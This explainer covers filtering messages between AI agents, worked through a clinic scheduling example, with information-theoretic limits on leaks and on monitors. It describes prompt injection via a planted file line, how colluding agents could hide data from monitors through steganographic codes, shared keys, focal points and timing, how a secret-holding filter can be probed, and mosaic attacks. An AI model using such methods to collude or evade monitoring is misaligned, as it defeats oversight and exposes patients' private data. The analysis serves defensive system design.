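# Filtering messages between AI agents after the sender has read the information

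## Agents, messages and what changes once a model has read something

Message filtering between AI agents is a safeguard for software in which several language models work on one task and send each other messages. A filter inspects each message before it reaches the receiver, then passes, blocks or changes it. Developers use filters to stop private data from spreading through a system and to keep harmful text from reaching an agent that might act on it. The main alternative is to keep the sensitive material from the sending agent altogether. Which of the two a system needs depends on how much a model's output still reflects something it has read, even when it is instructed not to reveal it.

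### Orchestrators, sub-agents and a clinic

Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool is any function the model can call, such as a database query or a calendar booking. The result of each call goes into the model's context, which is all the text available to the model when it produces its next output, including instructions, earlier messages, documents and tool results.

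In the most common arrangement, one agent, the orchestrator, divides the task among sub-agents, which do the work and report back. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends starting with this arrangement for most uses. Each sub-agent has its own context and may read tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), then return a summary of one or two thousand. The sub-agent is already selecting what to pass on, but it does so to save tokens, and it has read everything, including what it leaves out.

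Suppose a records agent at a clinic reads a patient's file, which holds a diagnosis and a four-digit PIN. A scheduling orchestrator needs to learn from the file which of eight appointment slots suits the patient, but it should not learn the diagnosis or the PIN.

Real systems can leak private information in ways that are easy to miss. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), a benchmark for privacy in multi-agent systems, describes a healthcare workflow in which a scheduling agent returned a clean appointment confirmation but sent the patient's complete medical record to a second agent that only had to verify something. In the benchmark's 1,000 test scenarios, the median private record has 29 fields, and the task needs only three of them.

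### Why an instruction does not undo the reading

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens so far, and the software picks one. In symbols, the model computes p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ are all the tokens in the context. For the records agent, these include the slot list, the diagnosis, the PIN, and any sentence telling it to keep the PIN private.

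Attention does this mixing. At each layer, the model updates its representation of a token using a weighted blend of information from other tokens in the context. According to Anthropic, n tokens have n² pairwise relationships. The weight on any one passage can be tiny, and many passages make no visible difference to a given answer. But an instruction such as "do not mention the diagnosis" adds tokens without deleting any, so the model computes its reply from both the diagnosis and the instruction.

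In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A second model then saw two stories written with different secret words and had to pick the one that matched a given word, so random guessing would score 50%. The secret word never appeared in any story, but the second model still scored between 64% and 79% for five of the seven story-writing models. For example, a model given the word "violin" wrote about a slender stringed instrument with a warm amber glow.

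A stricter instruction, to avoid every theme or image connected with the word, reversed the effect. Accuracy fell to 25% for Claude Opus 4.6 and to 8.8% for GPT-5.4, because the stories steered conspicuously away from the secret. One model hiding "patience" wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at speed. The stories still revealed information about the secret, since a reader who knew to flip the guesses would be right 75% and 91.2% of the time, respectively. Holtzman and West suggest that this happens because a model must attend to a word to avoid it.

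The secrets were single words and the main task was writing fiction, which leaves a writer many free choices. Short jokes leaked nothing. Opus told the same stock joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets, and output that varies so little can reveal little about the secret.

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, trained simple classifiers to detect a concept from the internal activity of three small open models. In the main model, Llama-3.1-8B, the classifiers' average score was 0.79 when the prompt forbade the concept and 0.16 when the prompt left it out, measured at the layer where the two scores differed most. Some of that gap is unsurprising, since a prompt that forbids white bears contains the words "white bear", but the score was still 0.66 when the prompt described the forbidden concept without naming it. The effect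 on the model's output was much smaller, and the evidence is correlational.

In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) found that the instruction "do not mention X" could make X more likely in most of the nine open models they tested, with GPT-OSS-20B the clear exception. They disabled attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention) one at a time and traced most of the effect to about 15 to 20 heads, concentrated in the middle layers.

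Good behaviour by the sender is weak evidence that a message is independent of what the sender read, though not every message reveals every secret. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that, in ordinary tasks, a model's harmless outputs carry some information about a secret even when the model correctly refuses to reveal it.

### Seven channels

A channel is any path by which one agent's output reaches another agent, a tool, a memory or a person. El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish seven channels. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) adds two properties that matter for filtering: whether the content is free text or sits in labelled fields, and whether the system's records show who will receive it.

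| Channel | In the clinic | Form | Receiver known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final output | The confirmation the patient sees | Free text | No |
| Inter-agent messages | The records agent's reply to the orchestrator | Free text | Yes |
| Tool inputs | The request to the calendar program | Fields | No |
| Tool results | The file the database returns | Mixed | No |
| Shared memory | A note that both agents can look up later | Fields | Yes, when an agent reads it |
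| Logs | Visible reasoning and a record of each step | Free text | No |
| Artifacts | A saved appointment letter | Mixed | No |

A filter can be placed on any of these, but it covers only that one. Even a perfect filter on the reply to the orchestrator won't remove a PIN that the records agent has copied into shared memory. Commercial filters mostly guard the final output, but El Yagoubi and colleagues found unneeded private data in the inter-agent messages of 68.8% of runs and in the final outputs of 27.2%.

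Tool results can be filtered before an agent reads them. Suppose the clinic runs a redaction program on the patient's file after the database returns it and before the records agent sees it. This limits what the agent reads. The same program could also clean the agent's outgoing messages, but that would be a different safeguard because it would act after the agent had read the file.

### Four kinds of filter

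Ogundoyin and Ikram break a filter's job into three steps: detect a sensitive value, decide whether this receiver may have it, and transform the value if not. The second step is easy to overlook. The records agent may hold the diagnosis, and a doctor's agent might be entitled to receive it, but passing it to the scheduler is a violation.

*Pattern or entity redaction* looks for text of a known shape, such as four digits in a row, or for names, dates and diseases that a small model has been trained to label. It removes each match or replaces it with a blank, a consistent pseudonym, or an encrypted value in the same format, so that a program that requires four digits still gets four. The method takes little computation and is predictable, but it will delete "1430" even when that is the time of an appointment, and miss a PIN spelled out in words. In a test on 1,000 segments of agent traffic,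 El Yagoubi and colleagues found that this method caught 18% of leaks. Most leaks were paraphrases, such as "being treated for diabetes" where the file had a diagnosis code.

A *language-model judge* reads the message and decides whether it discloses something it should not. On the same test, a judge caught 93% of leaks and wrongly flagged 6.2% of harmless segments. The designer has to choose how sensitive to make the judge. On a smaller hand-labelled set, the most sensitive setting missed 2.8% of leaks and wrongly flagged 12.4% of harmless text, while the least sensitive missed 21.3% and wrongly flagged 1.2%. A judge can detect that "bring your glucose meter" points to diabetes, but it has much less evidence when the message is "slot 3" and whether that leaks anything depends on why the agent picked that slot.

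A *paraphraser* rewrites every message in other words, without needing to detect anything. This scrambles the choices of phrasing, order and punctuation that might carry a trace of the secret. But a paraphraser has to keep the meaning to be useful, so a diagnosis stated plainly in the message will still be plain after the rewrite.

With a *fixed message format*, the developer lists the permitted values in advance and the system allows nothing else. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, for example, makes a model's response fit a template that the developer supplies. If the template lists the values allowed for a field, the model cannot use any others. The clinic's format would have one field with eight possible entries, so the sender could only choose among those eight. But the format is rigid, so if the patient needs wheelchair access and nobody thought to include a field for it, the orchestrator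 will not find out.

Even here, the records agent picks one of the eight entries with the diagnosis and the PIN among its inputs. Both are also among its inputs under the other three filters.

### Limiting what the agent reads

An access limit restricts what enters an agent's context, before the agent reads it. The clinic could give the records agent a query that returns only the patient's availability. If the PIN never enters the context, and nothing else there depends on it, the agent's message would be the same whatever the PIN was, a property security researchers call noninterference. No filter then has to recognise the PIN in the message.

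Current tools partly support this. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the documentation for its agent-building kit, a sub-agent normally starts without the parent's conversation or tool results, and a developer can restrict it to named tools. The separation is incomplete, because a sub-agent loads a project-wide instruction file by default, and a sub-agent created as a "fork" starts with a copy of the conversation so far, including any secrets in it.

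The agent can choose a suitable appointment without the patient's PIN, so withholding the PIN does no harm. But it may choose badly if it can't see the diagnosis, because a patient who must fast before a test needs an early slot. A person or program could solve this by reading the file first and passing on only "mornings", though that word is itself a small clue to the diagnosis. Designs based on information-flow control, which label data by sensitivity and trust and enforce rules on where it may go, have to deal with such derived facts explicitly.

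### Two aims and four senders

So far, the filter's aim has been to keep the orchestrator from learning the diagnosis. A filter can also keep false or hostile content from influencing the receiver. Suppose a stranger uses a web form to add a line to the patient's file instructing any AI that reads it to cancel the day's other appointments. Such a line can work because, according to Microsoft's documentation for agent developers, a model cannot distinguish an instruction the developer wrote from one that arrived inside the data. This attack is called prompt injection.

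A filter that blocks hostile instructions well may do nothing to protect private information, and vice versa. In Anthropic's kit, a scan checks each sub-agent's final message for text that imitates system instructions or a change of speaker. It neutralizes the imitations by inserting a character and sometimes adds a warning, but it never removes or rewords anything, so a PIN would pass through. The eight-slot format helps with both aims because the field has no room for a diagnosis in words or a hostile instruction, but it doesn't ensure that the chosen slot is correct.

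The demands on a filter also depend on the sender. A careful sender, like the models in the story experiment, identifies what to withhold and tries to leave it out, so whatever gets out does so through choices that nobody intended as a signal. A careless sender passes on the whole file because more context seems helpful. Redaction makes most sense for careless senders, because the private information tends to be stated explicitly. Half of the *AgentLeak* scenarios involve no attacker.

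A manipulated sender has read something that redirects it. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email told ChatGPT it had authority to look up employee profiles and to submit a name and address to an interface the email specified. The attack worked in half of the tests. An attacker who manipulates a sender this way can influence the wording of the sender's message, and may know what the filter looks for.

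A colluding sender coordinates with the receiver in ways the designer did not intend. If the records agent and the orchestrator share a convention, the records agent can disclose information in an ordinary-looking message that the orchestrator can decode. Redaction and judging both assume that a disclosure is recognizable, so they can miss one that is disguised this way.

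## How much information a filtered message can still carry

### The confinement problem

The records agent has to send the orchestrator something, and whatever it sends can depend on anything in the patient's file. Designers of operating systems met this difficulty in the 1970s. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who has to give private data to a program that somebody else wrote, because the program needs the data to do its job. The customer wants to be sure that the program doesn't pass the data on to the program's owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem.

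Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious, such as writing the data to a file that the owner can open. Others use effects that nobody intended for communication. For instance, a program can vary its load on the machine, and a second program can detect the slowdown. Lampson called these covert channels, to distinguish them from legitimate channels, which the program needs for its work.

The legitimate channel in Lampson's example is the bill that the owner must receive. The program can encode private data in the amount. Restricting the form of the bill cuts the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. Eliminating the leak requires a stricter rule, which Lampson called masking, under which the customer rather than the program determines what goes into the channel. For a bill, the vendor would publish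 its prices and the customer would work out the amount. Masking every channel can take substantial resources, so Lampson suggested a less demanding alternative for customers who can tolerate some leakage, limiting how much a channel can carry.

The clinic's appointment slot is a legitimate channel like the bill, and the eight-slot format is the easier alternative. Two of Lampson's other conditions also apply to agents. A confined program must keep nothing from one call to the next, and any untrusted program it calls must be confined too. A records agent breaks the first condition if it saves notes for later, and the second if it hands the file to a sub-agent with unrestricted tools.

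### The prisoners' problem

In the worst case, the receiver is looking for the leak and has agreed with the sender on how to read it. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) traces the scientific study of this case to the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons, who posed the prisoners' problem in 1983. Two accomplices in separate cells can communicate only through a warden, who reads every letter and delivers only those that seem innocent. To plan an escape, they have to hide the plan inside a letter that looks ordinary. Hiding a message this way is called steganography.

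*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) considers a real case in which the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities to report, say, the number of missiles without revealing where they were. Each country needed to know that the other's equipment was sending nothing else. The paper explains that the host country could decrypt a transmission, confirm that it held exactly the agreed reading, and still miss a message hidden in the choice between valid forms of that reading. Under reasonable conditions, detecting the hidden channel was as hard as breaking the cipher.

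A passive warden only reads the letters, while an active warden also changes them. Anderson and Petitcolas describe twentieth-century postal censors who deleted lovers' X's from letters and moved the hands of watches in shipments. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, and the reply asked, "is father dead or deceased?" The change preserved the news but evidently disrupted something the receiver was relying on.

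In the clinic, a language-model judge is roughly a passive warden that can also stop delivery, and a paraphraser is an active warden. The records agent and the orchestrator resemble the prisoners only if they collude. But a limit on how much information two colluding agents can get past a filter also applies to a sender that isn't colluding, whether it is careful or careless.

### Noninterference

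*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) gives a precise condition for no information leaking at all. It models a computer system as a machine that changes state as users issue commands. One group of users is noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

To state this formally, let w be any sequence of commands by all the users, and let w∖G be the same sequence with the commands of group G deleted. Group G does not interfere with a user u if, for every possible w,

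output to u after w = output to u after w∖G.

The clinic could test the PIN in a similar way by running the records agent on the same file with every possible PIN and comparing what the orchestrator receives. Goguen and Meseguer's machines were deterministic, but a language model picks its tokens partly at random, so the natural version for agents requires each message to be equally likely whatever the PIN is.

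Goguen and Meseguer noted that noninterference does not rule out inference. For example, a patient who has dialysis every Monday, Wednesday and Friday is never free on those days. An agent that reads only the patient's calendar satisfies noninterference for the diagnosis field, because editing that field would not change the agent's messages. The orchestrator could still guess kidney disease from the pattern of free days. A PIN is easier to protect because it is normally unrelated to anything else in the file.

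### Mutual information and the effect of a filter

Most useful messages fail the test of noninterference for something in the file, so it helps to measure by how much. Let S be the secret and M the message. The entropy of the secret,

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s),

is the receiver's uncertainty about it in bits before any message arrives. H(S | M) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The mutual information is the difference:

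I(S; M) = H(S) − H(S | M).

It is zero when the message is statistically independent of the secret, and it equals H(S) when the message settles the secret completely.

Now put a filter between the two agents and call its output M′. Suppose that the filter has no access to the secret, so its output depends only on the message and perhaps on random numbers of its own. Then

I(S; M′) ≤ I(S; M).

By the data-processing inequality, the filtered message M′ cannot carry more information about the secret than the original message M. M′ depends on the secret only through M, so a reader who already has M learns nothing more about the secret from M′. This holds for redaction programs, judges and paraphrasers, provided that none of them reads the patient's file. The inequality does not determine how much of the information the filter removes, which could be all of it or none.

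The inequality counts information whether or not a particular reader can use it. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the information in a message from the information its reader can use. For example, a French text can contain a lot of information but be useless to someone who understands only English. A paraphraser that turned an obscure hint into plain English would therefore satisfy the inequality and still leave the patient worse off.

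The guarantee fails if the filter has access to the secret. Suppose the clinic gives its filter the patient's real PIN and has it block any message that contains those four digits. Unlike a filter that blocks every four-digit number, this one would let "1430" through as an appointment time unless it matched the PIN. But the decision to block now depends on the PIN, so anyone who can see whether a message arrived learns something about it. A blocked "1430" would reveal the PIN. That would happen once in 10,000 times, and a delivered "1430" rules out only one candidate, so on average the decision reveals about 0.0015 bits.

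A hostile sender can do far better, even if it has never read the PIN. A message that lists 5,000 of the 10,000 possible PINs has an even chance of being blocked, and the outcome rules out half the candidates. Fourteen messages, each listing half of the remaining candidates, would be enough to find the PIN, because 2¹⁴ is 16,384, which is more than 10,000. A clinic that kept the PIN from the records agent but gave it to the filter would still let the agent find it.

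Lampson described a similar effect in file locks. An operating system may protect a file by stopping one program from writing to it while another is reading it. But the refusal lets the first program detect that another has the file open, and two cooperating programs can use this to send each other data one bit at a time.

### The PIN and the eight slots

With the eight-slot format, the clinic can calculate the worst-case leak. If all 10,000 PINs are equally likely, the PIN's entropy is log₂(10,000), or about 13.3 bits. A choice among eight slots can carry at most log₂(8) = 3 bits, however the sender chooses.

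The same format limits how often a receiver can guess the PIN correctly. The receiver has one best guess for each possible message, so eight possible messages allow at most eight different guesses. The real PIN will be among them at most 8 times in 10,000. Two messages allow 8 × 8 = 64 sequences, and so up to 64 different guesses, and each further message multiplies the limit by eight.

| Slot messages | Possible sequences | Capacity | Best chance of guessing the PIN |
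|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 bits | 0.01% |
| 1 | 8 | 3 bits | 0.08% |
| 2 | 64 | 6 bits | 0.64% |
| 3 | 512 | 9 bits | 5.12% |
| 4 | 4,096 | 12 bits | 40.96% |
| 5 | 32,768 | 15 bits | 100% |

Limiting the agents to one message protects the PIN almost completely, even if they collude perfectly. Four messages can carry 12 of the PIN's 13.3 bits, but the receiver would still be choosing between two or three candidates on average and would guess wrong more often than right. Five messages could carry the whole PIN.

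The clinic therefore has to count messages over the life of the secret. Five messages use up the protection, whether the patient has five appointments or an orchestrator asks five times because it rejected the first answers. The clinic can restart the count for a PIN by changing it, which isn't possible for a diagnosis.

A yes-or-no diagnosis also contains much less information than a PIN. Whether a patient has diabetes is at most one bit of information, and less if the condition is uncommon (about 0.47 bits if one patient in ten has it). A single slot choice can carry more than that, so a format that protects a PIN well for one message gives the diagnosis no guaranteed protection.

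These figures are upper limits, and an honest agent may leak far less. An agent that always returns the patient's earliest free slot reveals nothing about the PIN, however many messages it sends, because the PIN doesn't affect the choice. The clinic can rely on these limits without knowing whether the agent is honest.

The clinic can lower this limit by restricting the agent's choice of slot, which is an application of Lampson's masking. If the patient can make only two of the eight slots, and a program checks the agent's answer against the patient's calendar, the answer can carry at most one bit about the PIN, as long as the PIN is unrelated to the calendar. If the program also requires the earliest free slot, the agent has no choice left, and the answer carries no information about the PIN.

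The ceiling can also be too low if the agent has choices that the clinic hasn't counted. If it may decline to answer, silence becomes a ninth message, and the best chance of guessing the PIN after four messages rises from 41% to 66%. Timing can matter much more. Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, describes timing channels as ones that carry information by when something happens rather than what happens. If the agent can delay its reply and the receiver can distinguish 60 different delays, each reply has 8 × 60 = 480 possible forms. Each can then carry almost 9 bits, so two replies could carry the whole PIN. A filter could close that channel by releasing every message at a fixed time, but Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

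Free text has a much higher limit. A 1,000-token summary from a model with a 100,000-token vocabulary could in principle carry about 16,600 bits, enough for more than a thousand PINs. The practical figure is far lower because most of those token sequences would be gibberish, but it is hard to estimate, which is one reason to consider a paraphraser.

### What a perfect paraphraser leaves behind

A paraphraser changes the sender's choice of wording but keeps its choice of meaning. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) expresses this as a theorem. The paper treats message generation as two steps. Given an input x, the model first draws a fact or meaning φ from a distribution h(x), then draws a wording σ from a distribution g(φ), which depends only on the meaning. Together, the two steps must give the same distribution over messages as the model itself.

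An ideal paraphraser replaces σ with a fresh wording of the same meaning. In *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, Denamganaï (2026) specifies that the output must depend on the original message only through its meaning, and that the paraphraser must never see the secret. Motwani and colleagues prove that the remaining hidden channel has a capacity of at most H(h(x)), the entropy of the meaning.

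The proof follows the route of the data-processing inequality. The secret can influence the meaning, and the meaning determines how likely each new wording is, but the original wording has dropped out. In symbols, with σ′ for the new wording,

I(S; σ′) ≤ I(S; φ) ≤ H(φ).

The second step holds because the number of possible messages limits how much a message can reveal about a secret. For the clinic, the meaning is the choice of slot. Paraphrasing "slot 3 works best" as "the third appointment would suit" destroys any signal in the phrasing but leaves the 3 bits in the slot number.

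Capacity normally means the most a channel can carry, however the sender behaves, but the theorem uses H(h(x)), which depends on how the model currently behaves. If an honest agent always returns the earliest free slot, the entropy of its meaning for a given calendar is zero, so the theorem would put the capacity at zero. But a colluding agent in the same position could return any of the eight slots and send 3 bits. A bound that holds for every sender has to use the number of meanings the paraphraser lets through, which again gives log₂(8). The entropy of normal behaviour is the right bound for a sender that has to keep its usual mix of meanings, for example because a monitor would notice a change.

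The second difficulty is what x includes. Suppose x contains the diagnosis, and an agent always gives diabetic patients slot 1 and everyone else slot 2. Knowing x then removes all uncertainty about the message's meaning, so H(h(x)) is zero for every patient, even though the slot completely reveals the diagnosis. The entropy must instead measure how uncertain the meaning is to someone who has not read the secret.

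The theorem also assumes that meaning and wording separate cleanly. A message might mention the parking before the appointment time, or give a reason nobody asked for. Whether such choices count as wording or meaning depends on what the paraphraser preserves, and anything it preserves can carry information. The entropy in the theorem therefore depends on the particular paraphraser as much as on the message.

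Motwani and colleagues expect real channels to fall short of the bound for two reasons. First, a receiver can't always recover the intended meaning from the words. For example, "she has wings" may describe a bird or be a metaphor. Second, practical methods of steganography waste some of the available capacity. The first reason hardly applies to the clinic's slots, because "slot 3" has only one meaning. A fixed format permits few meanings, but the receiver can tell them apart without error.

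A filter could also change a message's meaning. Motwani and colleagues point out that this can damage the task and that a monitor often lacks the information to do it safely. If an agent's choices depend on events the monitor can't observe, the monitor can't distinguish a choice made for the task from one made as a signal. The clinic's filter could swap slot 3 for slot 5 to scramble a possible code, but without the patient's calendar, it might book an appointment the patient can't attend.

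### Codes that a monitor cannot detect

A warden may hope to notice that something is wrong without being able to read the hidden message. Christian Cachin's information-theoretic definition of secure steganography, from 1998, treats this as a statistical test. Let P_C be the distribution of innocent messages and P_S the distribution of messages that carry hidden content. Cachin measures the distance between them by the relative entropy

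D(P_C ‖ P_S) = Σ P_C(m) log₂ [P_C(m) / P_S(m)].

A code is ε-secure if the divergence between the two distributions is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero, which happens only when the distributions are identical.

A monitor that reads only the messages cannot detect a perfectly secure code better than chance. Any test that flags 5% of innocent messages will also flag 5% of coded ones, because both come from the same distribution. A more capable monitor would do no better. Denamganaï uses this result to argue that the evidence must come from elsewhere, such as what the receiver does after reading the message. Anwar and colleagues also look to the receiver's behaviour.

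Each message sent with an imperfect code adds to the evidence against the sender. If a monitor never accuses an innocent sender, it must miss at least a fraction 2^(−ε) of coded messages. With ε = 0.1 that is 93%, so the monitor is unlikely to catch a single message. Over 50 independent messages the distances add up to 5, and the minimum miss rate falls to about 3%. A sender therefore has to use an imperfect code sparingly, unlike a perfect one.

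Perfect security reduces capacity, and Motwani and colleagues' entropy is the right measure of what remains. A sender that must match the distribution of normal messages exactly can use only the variety those messages already have. Suppose the clinic's honest agent returns slot 1 90% of the time and each of the other seven slots equally often in the remaining 10%. The entropy of its choice is about 0.75 bits. Two agents passing the PIN without any statistical trace would need around 18 messages on average, compared with five if nobody was watching the pattern. Making an agent's normal behaviour more predictable would further reduce the capacity of the undetectable channel.

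The calculation assumes that the monitor knows the distribution of innocent messages. A monitor might learn this distribution for an appointment slot after seeing enough appointments. Learning it for free text from a language model is harder. Anwar and colleagues argue that the task is circular, at least for a model's written reasoning, because collecting innocent samples requires already being able to tell which samples are innocent. Normal reasoning also varies a great deal between models, so a distribution estimated from one may not fit another. In practice, a monitor may therefore fail to detect codes that are far from perfect.

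A message in the eight-slot format can carry at most 3 bits, even if it uses a code that no one can detect.

### What the colluding agents must share

Colluding agents must share some information before the first coded message. Motwani and colleagues list what each kind of steganography requires. In every kind, both agents must know which symbols the channel uses, how the sender encodes and how the receiver decodes. If the security depends on the monitor's limited computing power, they also need a public key or a shared pseudo-random number generator. For perfectly secure steganography, they need a one-time pad, a string of random bits that both hold, keep secret and use only once. These last two kinds also require both agents to know the model's sampling temperature, which controls how random its choices are.

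Such a shared key can make a message look independent of the secret. An encrypted PIN is a string of digits that reveals nothing without the key, but a reader who has the key can recover the whole PIN. If K is the key, I(S; M) can be zero while I(S; M | K) equals the full 13.3 bits. Motwani and colleagues conclude that this makes it hard to train an agent until its messages carry no information about a secret. The measurement means little if the developer doesn't know what the agents share, and searching through every possible pad is hopeless.

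Agents might reach some of this common ground without an explicit agreement. Motwani and colleagues suggest that they could settle on focal points, the options that stand out to both of them. Two copies of one model would presumably find the same options striking. But a convention that comes from the model's weights is hard to keep secret, since the clinic can run a third copy as the monitor. Anderson and Petitcolas apply the old cryptographic rule of assuming that the opponent knows the method, so security must depend only on the key.

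The clinic therefore has some control over whether the agents can use a strong code. Both agents need the same one-time pad, which they might get through shared memory, instructions that the monitor doesn't read, or notes from an earlier task. Blocking those routes also limits access, but to what the agents share instead of to the patient's file. Public-key methods are harder to block this way, because the receiver can publish the key the sender needs and keep the matching private key to itself.

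## Whether a filter can recognise forbidden content

A limit on the number of possible messages protects a secret without anyone having to understand them. Free text allows far too many possible messages for this to protect a PIN, so the clinic would need a filter that reads each message and recognises any that disclose something. Several papers argue that no filter can do this reliably. Most of them are about people questioning a chatbot, and their proofs usually assume that someone is trying to get forbidden content through, so they only partly apply to two agents at a clinic.

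### Judging a message by its meaning

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a filter as a function that returns a message unchanged if it is in P, the set of permitted messages, and otherwise replaces it with a permitted one, such as a refusal. A syntactic rule defines P by the text itself, for example "no four digits in a row", while a semantic rule defines P by what the text means or does, for example "nothing that discloses the PIN".

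Their case against semantic rules begins with messages that contain programs. By Rice's theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it behaves in a given way, unless all programs do or none do. Suppose the records agent sends the orchestrator some code to run, and the filter has to decide whether the code will ever print the PIN. The code could carry out an arbitrary calculation and print the PIN only if the calculation finishes. A filter that always judged such code correctly could also tell, for every calculation, whether it will finish, which Alan Turing proved impossible in the 1930s.

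*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that, for a model that can produce any finite text, an error-free filter exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which texts the policy forbids. A list of banned phrases meets this condition. If a policy does not meet it, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts, and a filter that stops everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many harmless texts.

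Real messages have a maximum length, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the undecidability result then doesn't strictly apply. A perfect filter exists in principle, because the number of possible messages is finite and the filter could hold a list of the forbidden ones. But a 1,000-token summary from a 100,000-token vocabulary has 10^5,000 possible forms, so nobody could compile that list by hand. Amer and colleagues also prove that, for an undecidable policy, no general method can take a length limit and produce the correct filter for it.

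Amer and colleagues prove that, for any policy and any fixed pattern of traffic, there is a filter that stops everything forbidden and blocks harmless messages as rarely as the designer likes. The filter passes the harmless members of a finite set of messages that covers nearly all the traffic, and blocks everything else. It may wrongly block infinitely many possible messages, but these rarely occur. The proof doesn't give a general way to build such a filter.

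For programs, the clinic can also check actions as they happen. If a monitor sees every action and can stop each one, it can enforce a ban on named actions exactly, for instance by halting the code before it opens the PIN field. This doesn't help with messages in words, because when delivering a text is itself the violation, the monitor still has to recognise whether the text contains forbidden content before delivering it.

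Most of the records agent's messages contain no code, though. Amer and colleagues extend the undecidability result to recipients that follow any instructions exactly and have unlimited time and memory, but they note that this is not a theorem about persuasion. The result gives no reason to think a judge would have trouble recognising "the patient has diabetes" as forbidden content.

### Codes that the receiver can reverse

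*LLM Censorship* also gives an argument that applies to messages of limited length. It assumes that a forbidden message remains forbidden after encryption if the receiver can decrypt it. Suppose a filter permits one message and forbids another. A capable sender could have used a code, known to the receiver, in which the permitted message stands for the forbidden one. The filter can't rule this out by reading the message, so it must forbid the permitted message too. The same applies to every other permitted message, so the filter has to permit everything or nothing.

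The proof assumes a sender that can apply the code, a receiver that can reverse it, and a filter that doesn't know which code they use. It also sets a very strict standard, forbidding any message that the receiver might be able to decode into something forbidden. By that standard the clinic can't permit "slot 3", which might stand for a diagnosis. Amer and colleagues instead define a policy as a fixed set of texts, regardless of who reads them, so they can say that a perfect filter exists for messages of limited length. The clinic needs a standard between these two, based on what its particular orchestrator can decode.

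A careless sender might spell out the PIN in words or give the diagnosis in French, but it uses no secret code, and a filter can reverse familiar transformations like these. The argument is much stronger when the agents collude, although Glukhov and colleagues say that it doesn't cover a filter that also reads the model's input. The clinic's filter could read the orchestrator's requests, which the two agents might otherwise use to agree on a code. Even that may not be enough. *Despite Instructions* (2026) reports that some pairs of agents, given no codebook, learned through repeated interaction to pass on a confidential finding while a monitor read every message.

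### Harmless pieces that combine

A filter can classify every message correctly and still let forbidden information through in pieces that are each permitted. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic attack. The receiver requests the pieces in separate conversations and then assembles them. Classifying individual pieces more accurately doesn't help, because the filter checks each one without access to the others or to the plan for combining them.

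In the extreme case, the filter permits only two messages. The receiver assigns them the values 0 and 1, then asks for the forbidden answer one bit at a time. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that only a filter that permits a single output can completely prevent this, which means the channel must have no capacity.

The attack needs a sender that will answer those questions and a receiver that knows how to assemble the pieces. A receiver that can obtain every letter of the alphabet, for example, still has to know which letters to put together. But pieces can also combine without any agent planning it. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) considers agents that each hold harmless data, such as one that links customer numbers to names and another that links the same numbers to medical devices. A receiver that questions both can connect a name to a probable illness.

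A filter that remembers earlier messages has a better chance of recognising forbidden content. According to *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026), a monitor can stop a task from being completed if it correctly groups all the task's requests, but an attacker can defeat the grouping by using new identities. The clinic runs both agents and knows which patient each request concerns, so it can group messages more easily than a public chatbot service. It would still need to decide when the messages together reveal too much.

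### Measuring what a receiver can infer

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure this. It distinguishes a security adversary, who tries to make a model produce a specific forbidden output, from an inferential adversary, who tries to work out a forbidden answer from replies that may all be acceptable. The inferential adversary fits the clinic well because the orchestrator can draw conclusions from the records agent's answers even if the records agent is honest and does not collude.

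Let p₀ be the probability that the observer gives to the correct forbidden answer before seeing any replies, and p₁ the probability afterwards. The impermissible information leakage is

p₁ log₂(p₁ / p₀).

The logarithm measures how much the probability has grown. Multiplying by p₁ gives more weight to cases where the observer ends up confident. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, but the first scores about 2.85 bits and the second about 0.03. The *expected* leakage adds up the scores for all forbidden answers and averages over the replies the observer might receive. Unlike mutual information, it excludes what the observer learns about permitted answers.

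A filter meets the proposed standard if the expected leakage over k replies stays below a chosen limit, whatever the observer asks and whatever it believed beforehand, within a stated range of beliefs. Checking every combination of k questions would be impractical, so Glukhov and colleagues derive a bound from single replies. If the filter keeps each reply's expected leakage to at most ε, then

total expected leakage ≤ kε + D₂ + D₃ + … + D_k,

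where D_j measures how far reply j depends on the earlier replies once the forbidden answer is fixed. If the replies have no such dependence, ten replies with a limit of 0.1 bits each can leak at most 1 bit in total. The extra terms are needed because two messages can each reveal nothing alone and everything together, as an encrypted text and its key do. Colluding agents could exploit this, so a filter that checks only the leakage from each message gives no useful guarantee against them.

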